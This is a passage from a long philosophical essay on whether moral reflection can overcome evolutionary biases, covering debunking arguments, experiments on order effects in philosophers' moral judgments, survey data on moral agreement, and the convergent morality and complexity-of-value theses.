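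A reviewer of McKay's paper objected that people can read, write and do science reliably, although selection never favored these abilities directly. McKay answers that these abilities are refined uses of language, observation and simple arithmetic, which selection did favor. His argument therefore allows for premise 4, but a defender of premise 5 has to name a reliable everyday ability of which moral judgment is a refined use. The ability to understand other minds is a plausible candidate, because our ancestors had many uses for accurate beliefs about what others wanted and felt. They could use it to recognize that a stranger was suffering, but not to learn that the suffering mattered.

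McKay, a theist, makes one exception to his dilemma. God might have guided evolution so that people could recognize moral truths, much as Wallace thought a superior intelligence had guided it.

### Impartiality and the badness of suffering

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that reason itself can show people that strangers matter. They defend universal benevolence, a principle from the nineteenth-century British philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It holds that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick found this principle as rational as egoism, the view that people have reason to promote only their own good, and could not decide between them.

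De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to decide between partiality and universal benevolence. According to *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland, 2019), they argue that selection would favor people who gave special weight to themselves, their children and their partners in cooperation. It might also favor treating strangers well when they could become trading partners or dangerous enemies, but it would not favor caring about strangers for their own sake. They conclude that evolution undermines our confidence in partiality but not in universal benevolence. They attribute universal benevolence to a general capacity for reason, which also allows people to grasp other truths. This is close to premises 4 and 5 of the argument for hope.

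Some critics doubt that universal benevolence has such a pure origin. People may have reached it by extending their evolved concern for relatives, or inherited it from Christian ethics. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) adds that writers' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already hold. He also thinks the argument applies poorly to egoism, because ancestors who cared only about themselves would probably have fared badly in small communities where everyone knew everyone. But in his main objection, he grants all the claims about evolution.

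Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To act on it, they need a further belief, such as that suffering is bad for the person who suffers. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would soon have died out. So if an evolutionary origin undermines the belief that parents should favor their own children, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad. Any successful defense of the belief about suffering could probably be used to defend partiality too.

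De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being equally, it gives no reason to prefer one to another, so people can go back to the reasons they had before. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should give up that belief instead of going back to their disagreement.

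Some ideas about well-being might survive evolutionary debunking, because evolution doesn't easily explain them. Kahane mentions a life of ascetic philosophical contemplation, celibate communion with God, and an ideal of artistic perfection in which pain might even be relished. An impartial morality built on these would be stranger than anything Singer has defended. If Singer rejected it because suffering is so clearly bad, he would be relying on the kind of intuition he has often told others to distrust.

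Singer and de Lazari-Radek could say that the badness of suffering is also evident to reason, so evolution happened to push people toward a truth they can confirm independently. But many people find it just as evident on reflection that they should put their own children first, and Sidgwick could not find a flaw in egoism.

Cosker-Rowland argues that this problem doesn't affect every attempt to debunk some moral beliefs and keep others. People who think all reasons for action depend on what a person desires, for example, may be able to do so without undermining their own view. This limits Kahane's objection but doesn't help de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who think people have reason to help strangers whatever they desire. At most, their argument shows that people can use reason to work out how to weigh different individuals' good once they know what is good.

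### Moral truths as truths about concepts

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau propose that some moral claims are "fixed points," which anyone with the relevant concepts can recognize as true just by understanding them. "Cruelty is wrong" would then be knowable in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried." In an early version of the idea, Shafer-Landau suggests that a person who sees nothing wrong with genocide, betrayal or sadism is not really talking about morality, even if they use the word "wrong." Evolution gives no reason to doubt people's ability to understand concepts, so reflection could safely start from these truths.

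McKay replies that understanding a concept doesn't show that anything fits it. Someone who understands the word "mermaid" knows that all mermaids have tails, but not that there are any mermaids. If wrongness is part of the concept of cruelty, people can know that all cruel acts are wrong without knowing that any act is cruel in this sense. If cruelty is instead purely descriptive, such as causing pain for fun, examples are easy to find, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would have to show how wrongness follows from the description alone. McKay doubts that anyone can.

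McKay also points to error theorists, who think that all claims that something is right or wrong are false. They understand moral concepts as well as anyone, yet deny the fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that conceptual truths are not always obvious. McKay finds this implausible here, because experts usually recognize difficult conceptual truths, whereas the fixed points seem obvious to nearly everyone except some of the experts. This objection is less decisive than his first, since philosophers who understand a concept often disagree about what it implies.

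### The comparison with mathematics

If evolved starting points make moral reflection unreliable, people may wonder why they don't make mathematical reflection unreliable too. Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher who has compared the two cases in detail, thinks debunkers rely on the claim that our moral beliefs would have been the same even if the moral truths had been different.

Something similar may hold for numbers if they exist independently of human thought. Suppose a forager sees two predators enter a cave and one leave, and infers that one is still inside. The inference is useful because there is a predator in the cave, and the forager would still do well to stay outside if numbers did not exist as abstract objects.

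McKay denies that the two cases are alike. Primates who were bad at simple mathematics would have formed a false picture of their surroundings and died sooner, so selection favored accurate starting points. Logicians and physicists then built their theories on these, which is why we can trust reflection in those subjects. But a moral belief can motivate useful behavior whether or not it is true.

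McKay explains why people can count things like predators correctly, which is most of what they want from arithmetic. He doesn't explain how they could know about independent abstract objects, if there are any. The comparison may therefore be a problem for realists about numbers without casting doubt on ordinary calculation. No part of ethics is as secure as ordinary calculation. Someone may be right that sharing food prevents quarrels, and selection may have favored noticing this, but whether they ought to share remains an open question.

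The claim about different moral truths is also hard to assess, because realists usually think basic moral truths could not have been different, just as two and two could not have made five. Cosker-Rowland rejects the principle that a belief loses its justification if we would have held it even if it were false. Suppose a jury has eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA evidence against a defendant. If a conspiracy had framed the defendant, the jury would have seen the same evidence and reached the same verdict. The verdict is still justified, because the jury has no good reason to think there was a conspiracy.

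Cosker-Rowland therefore proposes that a belief loses its justification only if we have good reason to think a misleading process actually produced it. For example, someone who learns they have taken a pill that makes red things look blue should stop trusting that the object in front of them is blue. We have good reason to think evolution happened, so debunkers can accept this principle. But they need evidence that selection produced the particular intuition they want to discredit, and Shafer-Landau thinks they have far too little.

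### Replies that assume some moral truths

Other realists accept that natural selection did not favor moral beliefs for being true, but argue that it led people to true beliefs anyway. Low air pressure causes both storms and falling barometer readings, so a falling barometer is a sign of a storm even though neither causes the other. The philosopher David Enoch uses a third factor of this kind to connect moral beliefs with moral truths. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favors creatures that try to survive, and so favors creatures that believe survival is good. If his assumption is right, their belief is true, even though its truth played no part in producing it.

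This explanation assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of belief that debunkers question. Its defenders reply, much as Hayward did with the example of eyesight, that everyone must make some assumption like this. Nobody can show that their mathematics is reliable without using some of it. Shafer-Landau makes a similar point about coincidence. Our perceptual beliefs, like our moral ones, are a tiny fraction of those we might have had, and if we had to set them all aside before asking whether our senses work, we could never conclude that they do.

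Kahane does not decide whether the third-factor reply is legitimate, but if it is, he thinks defenders of partiality could use it against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. They could assume that parents ought to favor their children, and then explain how selection led people to this truth. Realists in general face a similar difficulty. The philosopher Michael Ruse imagined people who had evolved to be more like bees and felt a duty to kill unproductive males. These people could assume that killing such males is good and explain their own reliability just as Enoch explains ours. People who assume that their senses are mostly reliable can still discover particular errors, as when they measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The bee-like people would not run into anything that conflicted with their assumption.

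Knut Skarsaune defends realism without assuming that any moral belief is true. If pain is bad, selection led people to a true belief by making them dislike pain. If pain isn't bad, people are badly mistaken about value, but they would be mistaken however they had formed their beliefs. Either way, he argues, evolution gives realists nothing new to worry about. Kahane points out that this argument doesn't support the belief that pain is bad. Premise 5 requires such support because it is about what people can find out.

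Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, tries to explain, without stating any moral truths, why moral beliefs are reliable. He imagines creatures that will survive only if they get into a cave blocked by a boulder. In one version, the boulder moves whenever a creature says "open sesame." In the other, the boulder has a traffic light on it, and the creature has to name the light's current color. Selection would favor successful signals in both versions. The traffic light case resembles perception, because the creature must respond to changing conditions. The "open sesame" case resembles basic moral belief, because realists think basic moral truths never change, so creatures could be born believing them.

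Dogramaci uses a view about meaning to get from successful signals to true beliefs. If creatures could enter the cave only by saying "red" when the light was green, their word "red" would mean green. In the same way, "open sesame" represents whatever condition makes it succeed, and since that condition always holds, the signal is always accurate. If moral beliefs get their content this way, we can conclude that the ones selection favored are mostly true before we identify them.

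He claims only that evolution explains the reliability of moral beliefs just as well as it explains the reliability of perception. He suspects that people see a difference because of how they describe the two. Our ancestors benefited from too many perceptions of colors, shapes and sounds to list, so people summarize by saying that selection favored "true" ones. Basic moral beliefs are few enough to list, so people can describe what selection favored without using the word "true". But selection did not favor truth as such any more in one case than in the other.

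Dogramaci's explanation works only if usefulness and truth go together as closely in ethics as they do in the cave example. If Ruse's bee-like people found it useful to believe that they ought to kill unproductive males, that belief would also count as true. We could accept this without contradicting ourselves only if their word for "ought" meant something different from ours, and then we would not be disagreeing with them. Street considers a similar view about the word "good" and doesn't classify it as realism, because neither group would be mistaken by any standard independent of both groups' attitudes. Dogramaci expects intelligent, social species to agree about the basics, such as that life and health are good, but this is a prediction about how they would evolve and does not follow from his view of meaning.

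### If moral truth depends on attitudes

Street thinks we should respond to her dilemma by giving up realism, not morality. If what is valuable for Oona depends on what she would endorse after ideal reflection, her evolved attitudes help make things valuable for her, rather than being questionable evidence about something separate from her. It would be no coincidence that her values often match the truth about what is valuable for her, since that truth depends partly on them. For an idealizing subjectivist, then, premise 5 requires only that Oona can work out what her own attitudes would lead her to endorse.

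Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on attitudes. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before, but it no longer bothers them. If a drug made a patient enjoy the sensation, a realist who thinks the sensation is bad in itself would have to say that the patient still has a reason to stop it, which is hard to believe. If the realist answers that a sensation is pain only when the person dislikes it, an attitude is part of what makes it pain.

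Kahane summarizes the case against realism as follows. Realism and evolution together imply that we have no moral knowledge, but we do have some, so if we accept evolution, we should reject realism. The claim that we have moral knowledge is plausible because it is hard to doubt that suffering is bad. But an error theorist could accept that realism and evolution together rule out moral knowledge, and conclude that nobody knows any moral truths.

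Giving up realism also creates a problem for people who hope that reflection will lead to impartial values. Most people's attitudes are partial, so if moral truth depends on attitudes, universal benevolence becomes much harder to defend. Kahane suspects that many people would still rather give up universal benevolence than the view that pain is bad. An anti-realist also can't say that Ruse's bee-like people are missing a moral truth if, after ideal reflection, they still endorse killing unproductive males.

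Shafer-Landau doubts that anti-realists escape the evolutionary argument so easily. They need to know how attitudes determine moral truth, for example which kind of reflection counts as ideal, and selection may have influenced their views about this too. If they may trust these views without first proving that evolution has not distorted them, he thinks realists should have the same right. A subjectivist could answer that Oona's own attitudes also determine which reflection is ideal for her. Evolution would then not have misled her about the right procedure, though she may still be torn between procedures.

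## What studies of people who reflect have found

Psychologists can test whether someone like Oona would revise a moral belief after noticing a conflict, and whether she would judge the same cases differently if she saw them in a different order. Their experiments bear mainly on premises 1 and 2 of the argument for hope. Surveys of philosophers and of whole countries give some idea of how much people agree after years or generations of argument.

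### One counterexample

Premise 1 assumes that people use some of their moral judgments to correct other judgments, but they may not do this readily. In earlier research, people who read evidence against their opinion of the death penalty often took it as support for that opinion and became more extreme. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, suspected that people would be less defensive when two of their own beliefs conflicted.

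Most people strongly accept that in life or death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives." In one study, researchers set this principle against a case in which someone could save five dying patients by taking one person's organs, which almost everyone thinks would be wrong.

In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories one morning. Some read the transplant case last, and the rest never saw it. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle and five other statements on a sliding scale without numbers, which made it hard to remember an answer and repeat it. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. Among these 67, those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening. Psychologists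 usually count differences of this size as medium to large.

The second experiment began with 373 people, and the final analysis included 117. Two groups did not rate the principle until the evening, and only one of them had read the transplant case. A random person from that group had a 67 percent chance of agreeing with the principle less than a random person from the other group. If the case had made no difference, the chance would have been 50 percent. People apparently revised the principle without anyone asking them about it.

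About two thirds of the participants dropped out of each experiment. Their morning ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who returned, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the evidence of a change comes from comparing two groups rather than tracking individuals. The researchers stopped after six hours, so the revision may not have lasted until the next morning.

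Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may have accepted "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing. If so, they corrected what Huemer calls an overgeneralization, much as people give up the principle about causes when they hear about the two assassins. This correction is real but easy, and someone who had defended a principle in public for years would probably find it harder to give up.

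The participants kept their judgment about the case and weakened the principle. Greene, who distrusts the similar intuition about the footbridge, might say that they should have revised their judgment about the case instead. The experiments support the claim in premise 1 that people can use one moral judgment to correct another. But they covered only one round of correction, and premise 1 also requires that people's judgments eventually stop changing as they repeat the process.

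### The same cases in a different order

If reflection settles, its result may still depend on accidents along the way, as it did for the simulated people who met difficult cases in different orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, looked for this in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They used three kinds of paired cases:

- harming one person to save five, either as a side effect or as a means
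- equally reckless acts with different results, such as drunk driving that kills someone and drunk driving that harms nobody
- active and passive harm, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own

The order of the cases affected all the groups' judgments about equally. It also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which implies that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had seen the side-effect case first, 62 percent supported the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen it second.

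Three years later, the same researchers tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one, called Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into its path (Push) or pulls a lever that drops a person there (Drop).

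People who judged Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2. People who had just judged Push or Drop gave it an average of 4.2, so they were more likely to rate the two cases they judged the same.

| Who rated both cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
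| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The effect looks largest among the ethics specialists, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference from other philosophers could be chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that made the effect smaller. It was no smaller among the 77 percent of philosophers who already knew these problems, the 20 percent who considered themselves experts on them, or the 40 percent who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment.

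They also asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first case and 66 on the second, about twice as long as the rest. Reflection did affect their verdicts, as 39 percent of them rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the other participants. But there was no sign that it made the verdicts depend less on the order of the cases.

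A second set of questions tested the effect of wording. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program saves 200 for certain, and another has a one in four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. When the question described how many people would "be saved", 32 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble. When it described how many would "die", 79 percent did, although the two descriptions were equivalent. Among the other participants, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

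David Mandel has suggested that it may be reasonable for the wording to affect people's answers, because they might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second such question people answered. Instead, people who had just seen the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

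The experiment tested only early steps of reflection, which limits what it implies about premise 1. 98 seconds is probably too short to reach reflective equilibrium, and the researchers did not ask participants to compare their two ratings and reconsider the first. After a longer discussion, someone who rated Switch 3 and then Push 5 might agree with someone who saw the cases in the other order and rated both 5. But these limits don't explain why the order also affected philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion. If their reflection had settled on a view of these cases, the order should not have mattered. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the result surprised them, and they still doubt that the order would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on trolley problems.

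Judgments about principles may be more stable than judgments about cases. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the earlier effect of case order on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. Fifty-nine percent accepted it after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing it second. However, which cases philosophers saw did affect their answers about another principle. After judging Drop, 32 percent said that it is better to harm one person face to face than impersonally when this helps several others, compared with 22 percent after judging Push.

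Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in expert judgment. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) report that philosophers, like other people, judge a moral case differently depending on whether it is about themselves or someone else. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) presents evidence that experts' judgments about free will vary with their personality. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed the order effects.

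*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports how 1,785 philosophers answered up to 100 questions each in 2020. The results suggest that most of philosophers' opinions are less sensitive to question order than their trolley judgments are. The order effect for trolley cases appeared again. Among those who would not push the man off the footbridge, about 33 percent also refused to divert the trolley if they had answered the footbridge question first, compared with about 16 percent if they had answered it second. But Bourget and Chalmers found no reliable order effect in nine other pairs of related questions, including one that paired the footbridge with general moral theories. When they checked every possible pair, only one other effect stood out, between two questions with no obvious connection. Trolley problems may be unusual because many people have only a weak intuition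 about diverting the trolley, which a strong reaction to the preceding case can easily change.

### What philosophers agree on

Moral philosophers spend their careers doing something close to what premise 1 describes. The survey gives mixed evidence on whether this has moved them toward agreement. Its question about general theories offered deontology (some acts are wrong even if they would have the best consequences), consequentialism, and virtue ethics (which starts from what a person of good character would do). People could accept more than one, and the remaining percentages were other answers.

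| Question | Most common answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Diverting the trolley | Divert it, 63% | Don't, 13% |
| Footbridge | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
| Eating meat | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, 45% |
| General moral theory | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |

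Philosophers agree about some practical questions but hardly at all about the moral theories meant to answer them. Two randomly chosen philosophers who each accepted exactly one of the three theories would accept the same one 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the theories were equally popular. Two randomly chosen philosophers who took a side on abortion would agree 76 percent of the time.

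This matters for premise 2 because, if the three theories are real rivals, at least 62 percent of the philosophers who chose only one of them chose wrongly. Only 38 percent of that group chose the most popular theory. Agreement seems more likely on the practical questions, but answers to these are often correlated with beliefs from outside ethics. Philosophers who believe in God were much less likely to think abortion permissible, with a correlation of −0.65, where −1 would be a perfect opposition. A wide reflective equilibrium includes such background beliefs, so reflection on ethics alone would probably not end this disagreement.

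Among people who took both of Bourget and Chalmers's surveys, in 2009 and 2020, the share who accepted only consequentialism fell from 29 to 24 percent. The share who accepted only deontology fell from 23 to 21 percent, and the share who accepted only virtue ethics rose from 16 to 19 percent. More people gave some other answer, though the second survey made it easier to combine theories. No theory was gaining on the others fast enough to produce agreement soon.

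Most changes in this group, across all subjects, were under two percentage points, which Bourget and Chalmers think fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. But these are net changes, so if ten people adopt a theory and ten others abandon it, its share stays the same. The largest change was on the trolley problem, where the share who would divert the trolley fell from 75 to 67 percent. The 2020 survey included a footbridge question that the 2009 survey lacked, so some people who seemed to have changed their minds may only have been reacting to the case they had just read, not reporting a view they had reached through reflection.

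### Who becomes a philosopher

Even when philosophers agree, this may be because of who joined the profession rather than what they learned in it. Suppose 50 of 100 graduate students accept a view and 50 reject it. If 40 of the first group become professors but only 20 of the second do, two thirds of the professors will accept the view, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The clearest sign of such selection is in the philosophy of religion, where 78 percent of specialists believe in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have persuaded some specialists, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say they can't tell from their data which influence is stronger.

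It is also unclear whether studying ethics changes people's moral views. An earlier study found that 60 percent of ethicists and 45 percent of other philosophers took a negative view of eating meat. In the 2020 survey, 49 percent of specialists in normative ethics favored vegetarianism or veganism, against 45 percent of all respondents. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), which compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, also reports that ethicists had somewhat stricter attitudes on some issues. Years of argument may have convinced them, or people who already worried about animals and charity may have been drawn to ethics. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record students' views before their first ethics course, follow them for years, and compare them with similar students who studied something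 else.

Training can also produce agreement that is weak evidence of correctness, because students' judgments are not independent. Students learn partly from their teachers which intuitions to take seriously, and they read the same papers about the same cases.

Only 23 percent of the 7,685 philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey. Women were underrepresented, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and specialization, no figure for the three moral theories changed by much more than two percentage points. They could not correct for selection into the profession. Most of the philosophers invited worked in six English-speaking countries, and about 80 percent of respondents described their tradition as analytic, so the survey is weak evidence of what people trained in other traditions would conclude.

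### Whether societies are converging

Whole societies have less training in common. Huemer argued in 2016 that their history supports moral realism, which is relevant to premise 5. Over several centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, given women the vote and stopped using torture as an ordinary punishment. He describes this as a movement toward liberal values, which treat people as equals, respect their dignity and oppose needless violence and coercion. He argues that human genes can't have changed enough in that time to explain the movement, and that local custom doesn't explain why such different societies moved in the same direction. He concludes that people gradually discovered that liberal values are correct.

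The philosopher Jeroen Hopster replies that other causes explain the movement better. He points to socialization, shared technology and economic life, lessons from past disasters, the need for rules that help large societies cooperate, and people's efforts to be consistent. For example, someone who demands rights for their own group may see no relevant difference between it and another group, and so demand the same rights for the other group. This is moral reflection of the kind premise 1 describes, and it could spread through many societies even if there were no independent moral truth to discover.

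Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, similarly attributes the adoption of liberal values to two main causes. Many people adopt them because they benefit from them. And as societies grow richer, they become better at suppressing violence and make it easier for people to empathize with one another, which also encourages liberal values. Cofnas thinks neither process tracks moral truth.

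His first cause is a good reason for suspicion, since self-interest is a bias that Huemer recommends discounting. The second is harder to assess, because prosperity may remove a bias instead of adding one if it makes people less afraid of strangers. Rawls wanted judges to be safe from the consequences of their verdicts because fear distorts judgment. Cofnas answers that beliefs based on empathy have an evolutionary explanation too, so the question is again whether such an explanation discredits a belief.

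Cofnas also grants that every naturalistic explanation of moral beliefs is speculative and describes only how they could have arisen. He thinks this is enough, because if we can explain the beliefs without moral facts, we need not assume any exist. Huemer argues that discovery is the best explanation, so a plausible rival weakens his argument even without proof, though a realist may reasonably want evidence that these causes actually operated. Cofnas concludes that the convergence by itself supports neither realism nor its denial.

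More recent data make it less clear that societies are converging at all. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported that national values had grown further apart since the early 1980s. They used the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries have answered many of the same questions over several decades. Countries diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, which are close to the values Huemer had in mind, and the gap widened mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

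Countries can grow apart while moving in the same direction. If support for some freedom rises from 60 to 90 percent in one country and from 20 to 30 percent in another, both have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 40 to 60 points. Huemer could say that some societies are discovering the truth faster than others, but he would have to explain why, and he could no longer cite their growing agreement as evidence. Forty years is also a short part of the history he describes. Most people answer values surveys with the opinion they have at the time, so survey results are weaker evidence about reflection than the experiments are.

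### Measuring mistakes without knowing the answers

Researchers can sometimes show that people are judging badly without knowing which judgments are right. Suppose one of the two programs for fighting the disease is better. If it is the safe one, 79 percent of the philosophers who read one wording chose wrongly, as did 32 percent of those who read the other, for an average error rate of 55.5 percent. If it is the gamble, the average error rate is 44.5 percent. Either way, the philosophers did about as well as people tossing a coin, which is a problem for premise 2 because it requires starting judgments that are better than chance.

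A similar calculation can't show that people are judging well because, as with the groups of 101 voters, the size of a majority doesn't indicate whether it is right. Of the philosophers who took a side on first-trimester abortion, 86 percent considered it permissible. If there is one correct answer, either 14 percent or 86 percent of them are wrong.

An idealizing subjectivist, who thinks the correct values for a person are those they would endorse after ideal reflection, might deny that everyone's answer has to be the same. On this view, an experiment could come closer to measuring correctness. Someone who reached the same view however the cases were ordered or worded, and however long they thought, would have good evidence of what they would ideally endorse. No experiment has tested anyone nearly that thoroughly. Even if a million people passed such a test and all gave the same answer,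 a realist would still have to decide whether that answer was correct or a shared mistake.

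## Whether minds with different origins would agree

A million thoughtful people might give the same answer to a moral question only because they are all human. The philosopher Michael Smith, much like Huemer, argues that moral views have moved closer together because people can know moral facts. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies much as Hopster does, and adds that a realist would have to use historical evidence to show that people agreed for the right reasons.

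Agreement between humans and minds with a different history would be harder to attribute to a shared bias than agreement among humans. Suppose a moral question has ten possible answers and nearly all reflective humans choose the same one. They would probably do so if reflection led to the truth, but also if they had all inherited the same bias. Now suppose a species from another planet reflects for a long time and chooses the same answer. The chance of this might be 90 percent if reflection leads both species to the truth, and 10 percent if each follows its own bias and the two biases are unrelated. The match would then multiply the odds of the first explanation over the second by nine.

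However, the two biases may be related. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar eyes because they faced similar problems. Any social species may have to raise young, return favors and deal with cheats, so another species might favor its own group as humans do. Agreement would be better evidence if selection had pushed both species away from the answer they agreed on, such as that outsiders matter as much as neighbors.

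### The convergent morality thesis

Some people expect wide agreement between humans and species with different origins, although nobody has met such a species. According to the convergent morality thesis, more than a tiny fraction of possible minds, including humans, would end up with roughly the same values after ideal reflection. The thesis is about what minds would conclude, so an anti-realist can accept it. A realist can reject it if they think few minds can discover moral truths.

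Those who expect such minds to agree start from human experience. Someone who reflects can often expect to reach views that their earlier self would have found persuasive. People also tend to defer to those who have thought longer about a question. If they had to give someone control of the future, many would care more about whether that person would work hard to find out what is right than about the person's current opinions. These impressions are stronger for ethics than for taste, but not as strong as for mathematics.

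Impressions of agreement are also stronger for people from similar cultures, which suggests a less hopeful explanation. People may find one another's arguments persuasive because they share assumptions or want to fit in. Surveys of philosophers and of whole countries show less agreement than these impressions suggest.

One defender gives the thesis a probability of about 75 percent but says that this figure could easily change. On this defender's account, human morality developed largely because it helped people have children and helped their societies prosper, and reflection has since taken people beyond that purpose. There are then three possibilities:

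1. Each person would eventually reach significantly different values, and the agreement that reflection now seems to produce would not last (40 percent).
2. Many humans would agree, but on values that depend on human peculiarities, so other minds would not share them (15 percent).
3. Humans would reach something more universal, which some other minds would reach too, perhaps mainly those that evolved in social groups (45 percent).

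Only the third possibility fits the thesis, so it is odd that its probability is so far below 75 percent. The defender also thinks that minds might come to share an aim through bargaining, which could explain some of the difference. Out of 100 cases, reflection alone would not produce wide agreement in 55, and bargaining would have to succeed in 30 of those to explain all of the difference. That is a lot to expect, since the defender admits to not understanding well how such bargaining would work.

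### Is agreement among humans alone too complicated?

The second possibility, that humans would agree only with one another, gets just 15 percent because it seems more complicated than the others. It would require something special about humans, whereas the other possibilities are that one pattern holds for all reflective minds or that there is no pattern.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that states a hypothesis, offers a way to make this precise. A common rule is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, or binary digit, in that program. The defender's figures make the third possibility three times as probable as the second, a difference of about 1.6 bits. But specifying what makes a mind human would take far more than two bits. With 20 extra bits, the second possibility would start out about a millionth as probable as the third. The figure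 of 15 percent is therefore an intuitive penalty rather than a calculated one. A difference of 1.6 bits would also mean little, because switching to another programming language can easily add or remove that many.

Singling something out does often take information. According to *Complexity and Intelligence*, a program for the entire history of the universe might need only about 500 bits, enough to state the laws of physics. A program that printed only the Earth would be much longer, because it would also have to specify where in the universe to look. But the Earth still has features of its own, because the same simple laws produce different results under different local conditions. The length of the rule a hypothesis proposes should count against it, but the length of a list of the places where that rule has a certain result should not.

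A simple rule could make humans agree only with one another. Suppose two minds reach the same values only if the distance between their starting points is within some limit. The most different humans are 1 unit apart, and the nearest reflective species elsewhere is 100 units from all of them. If the limit is below 1, some humans will never agree. If it is between 1 and 100, all humans will agree with one another but not with the other species. If it is above 100, the two species can agree. If the limit is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between 0.01 and 10,000, each outcome has a probability of one third. If the other species were 1,000 units away instead, the probability that humans would agree only with one another would be one half.

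A defender could answer that the thesis is about possible minds, which can differ from humans by any amount, however small, so it would be a coincidence if agreement stopped exactly at the boundary of our species. But humans might still agree only with minds very much like their own, which could be a tiny fraction of all possible minds.

### The complexity of value

Yudkowsky and others hold the complexity of value thesis, which says that human values have no short description because people care about many separate things that no simple principle captures. Yudkowsky also thinks that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out even one of these things might make the future worthless. Carlsmith (2024) discusses some of his examples in *An even deeper atheism*. People who never got bored might replay one excellent experience forever, and people who didn't care about reality might spend their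 lives in machines that give them pleasant illusions.

Saying that values are complex is different from saying that they are fragile. A long list of values could survive the loss of one item, and a short principle might become useless if someone changed a word. How much fragility matters depends on which mistakes are likely. The researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, points out that human faces are also fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But computer systems that learn to produce pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose.

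The convergent morality thesis contradicts the complexity of value thesis, even if a full list of human values would be extremely long. If many minds would reach the same values, a short program could identify those values as whatever an evolved social mind would want after reflection, though running it might take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, a short program can produce the first billion digits of pi, even though they look random.

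The program would also have to specify what counts as reflection, which has proved hard to do even for one person. If such minds would disagree, it would also have to specify which of their conclusions to use. Choosing among 1,000 equally common conclusions takes about 10 more bits, which is very little compared with the information in a library, so human values could have a fairly short description even without wide agreement.

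### What reflection can get from its starting point

Anything a closed process produces follows from how it began. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a computer program that evolves 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner may look far more intricate than its ancestors, but its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than the program's, because anyone could get the same organism by running the program again.

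The same is true of a person's reflection if it follows a definite method. Let S be their starting judgments, M their method of revising them, X everything they experience along the way, and E the view they finally reach. Then

K(E) ≤ K(S, M, X) + c,

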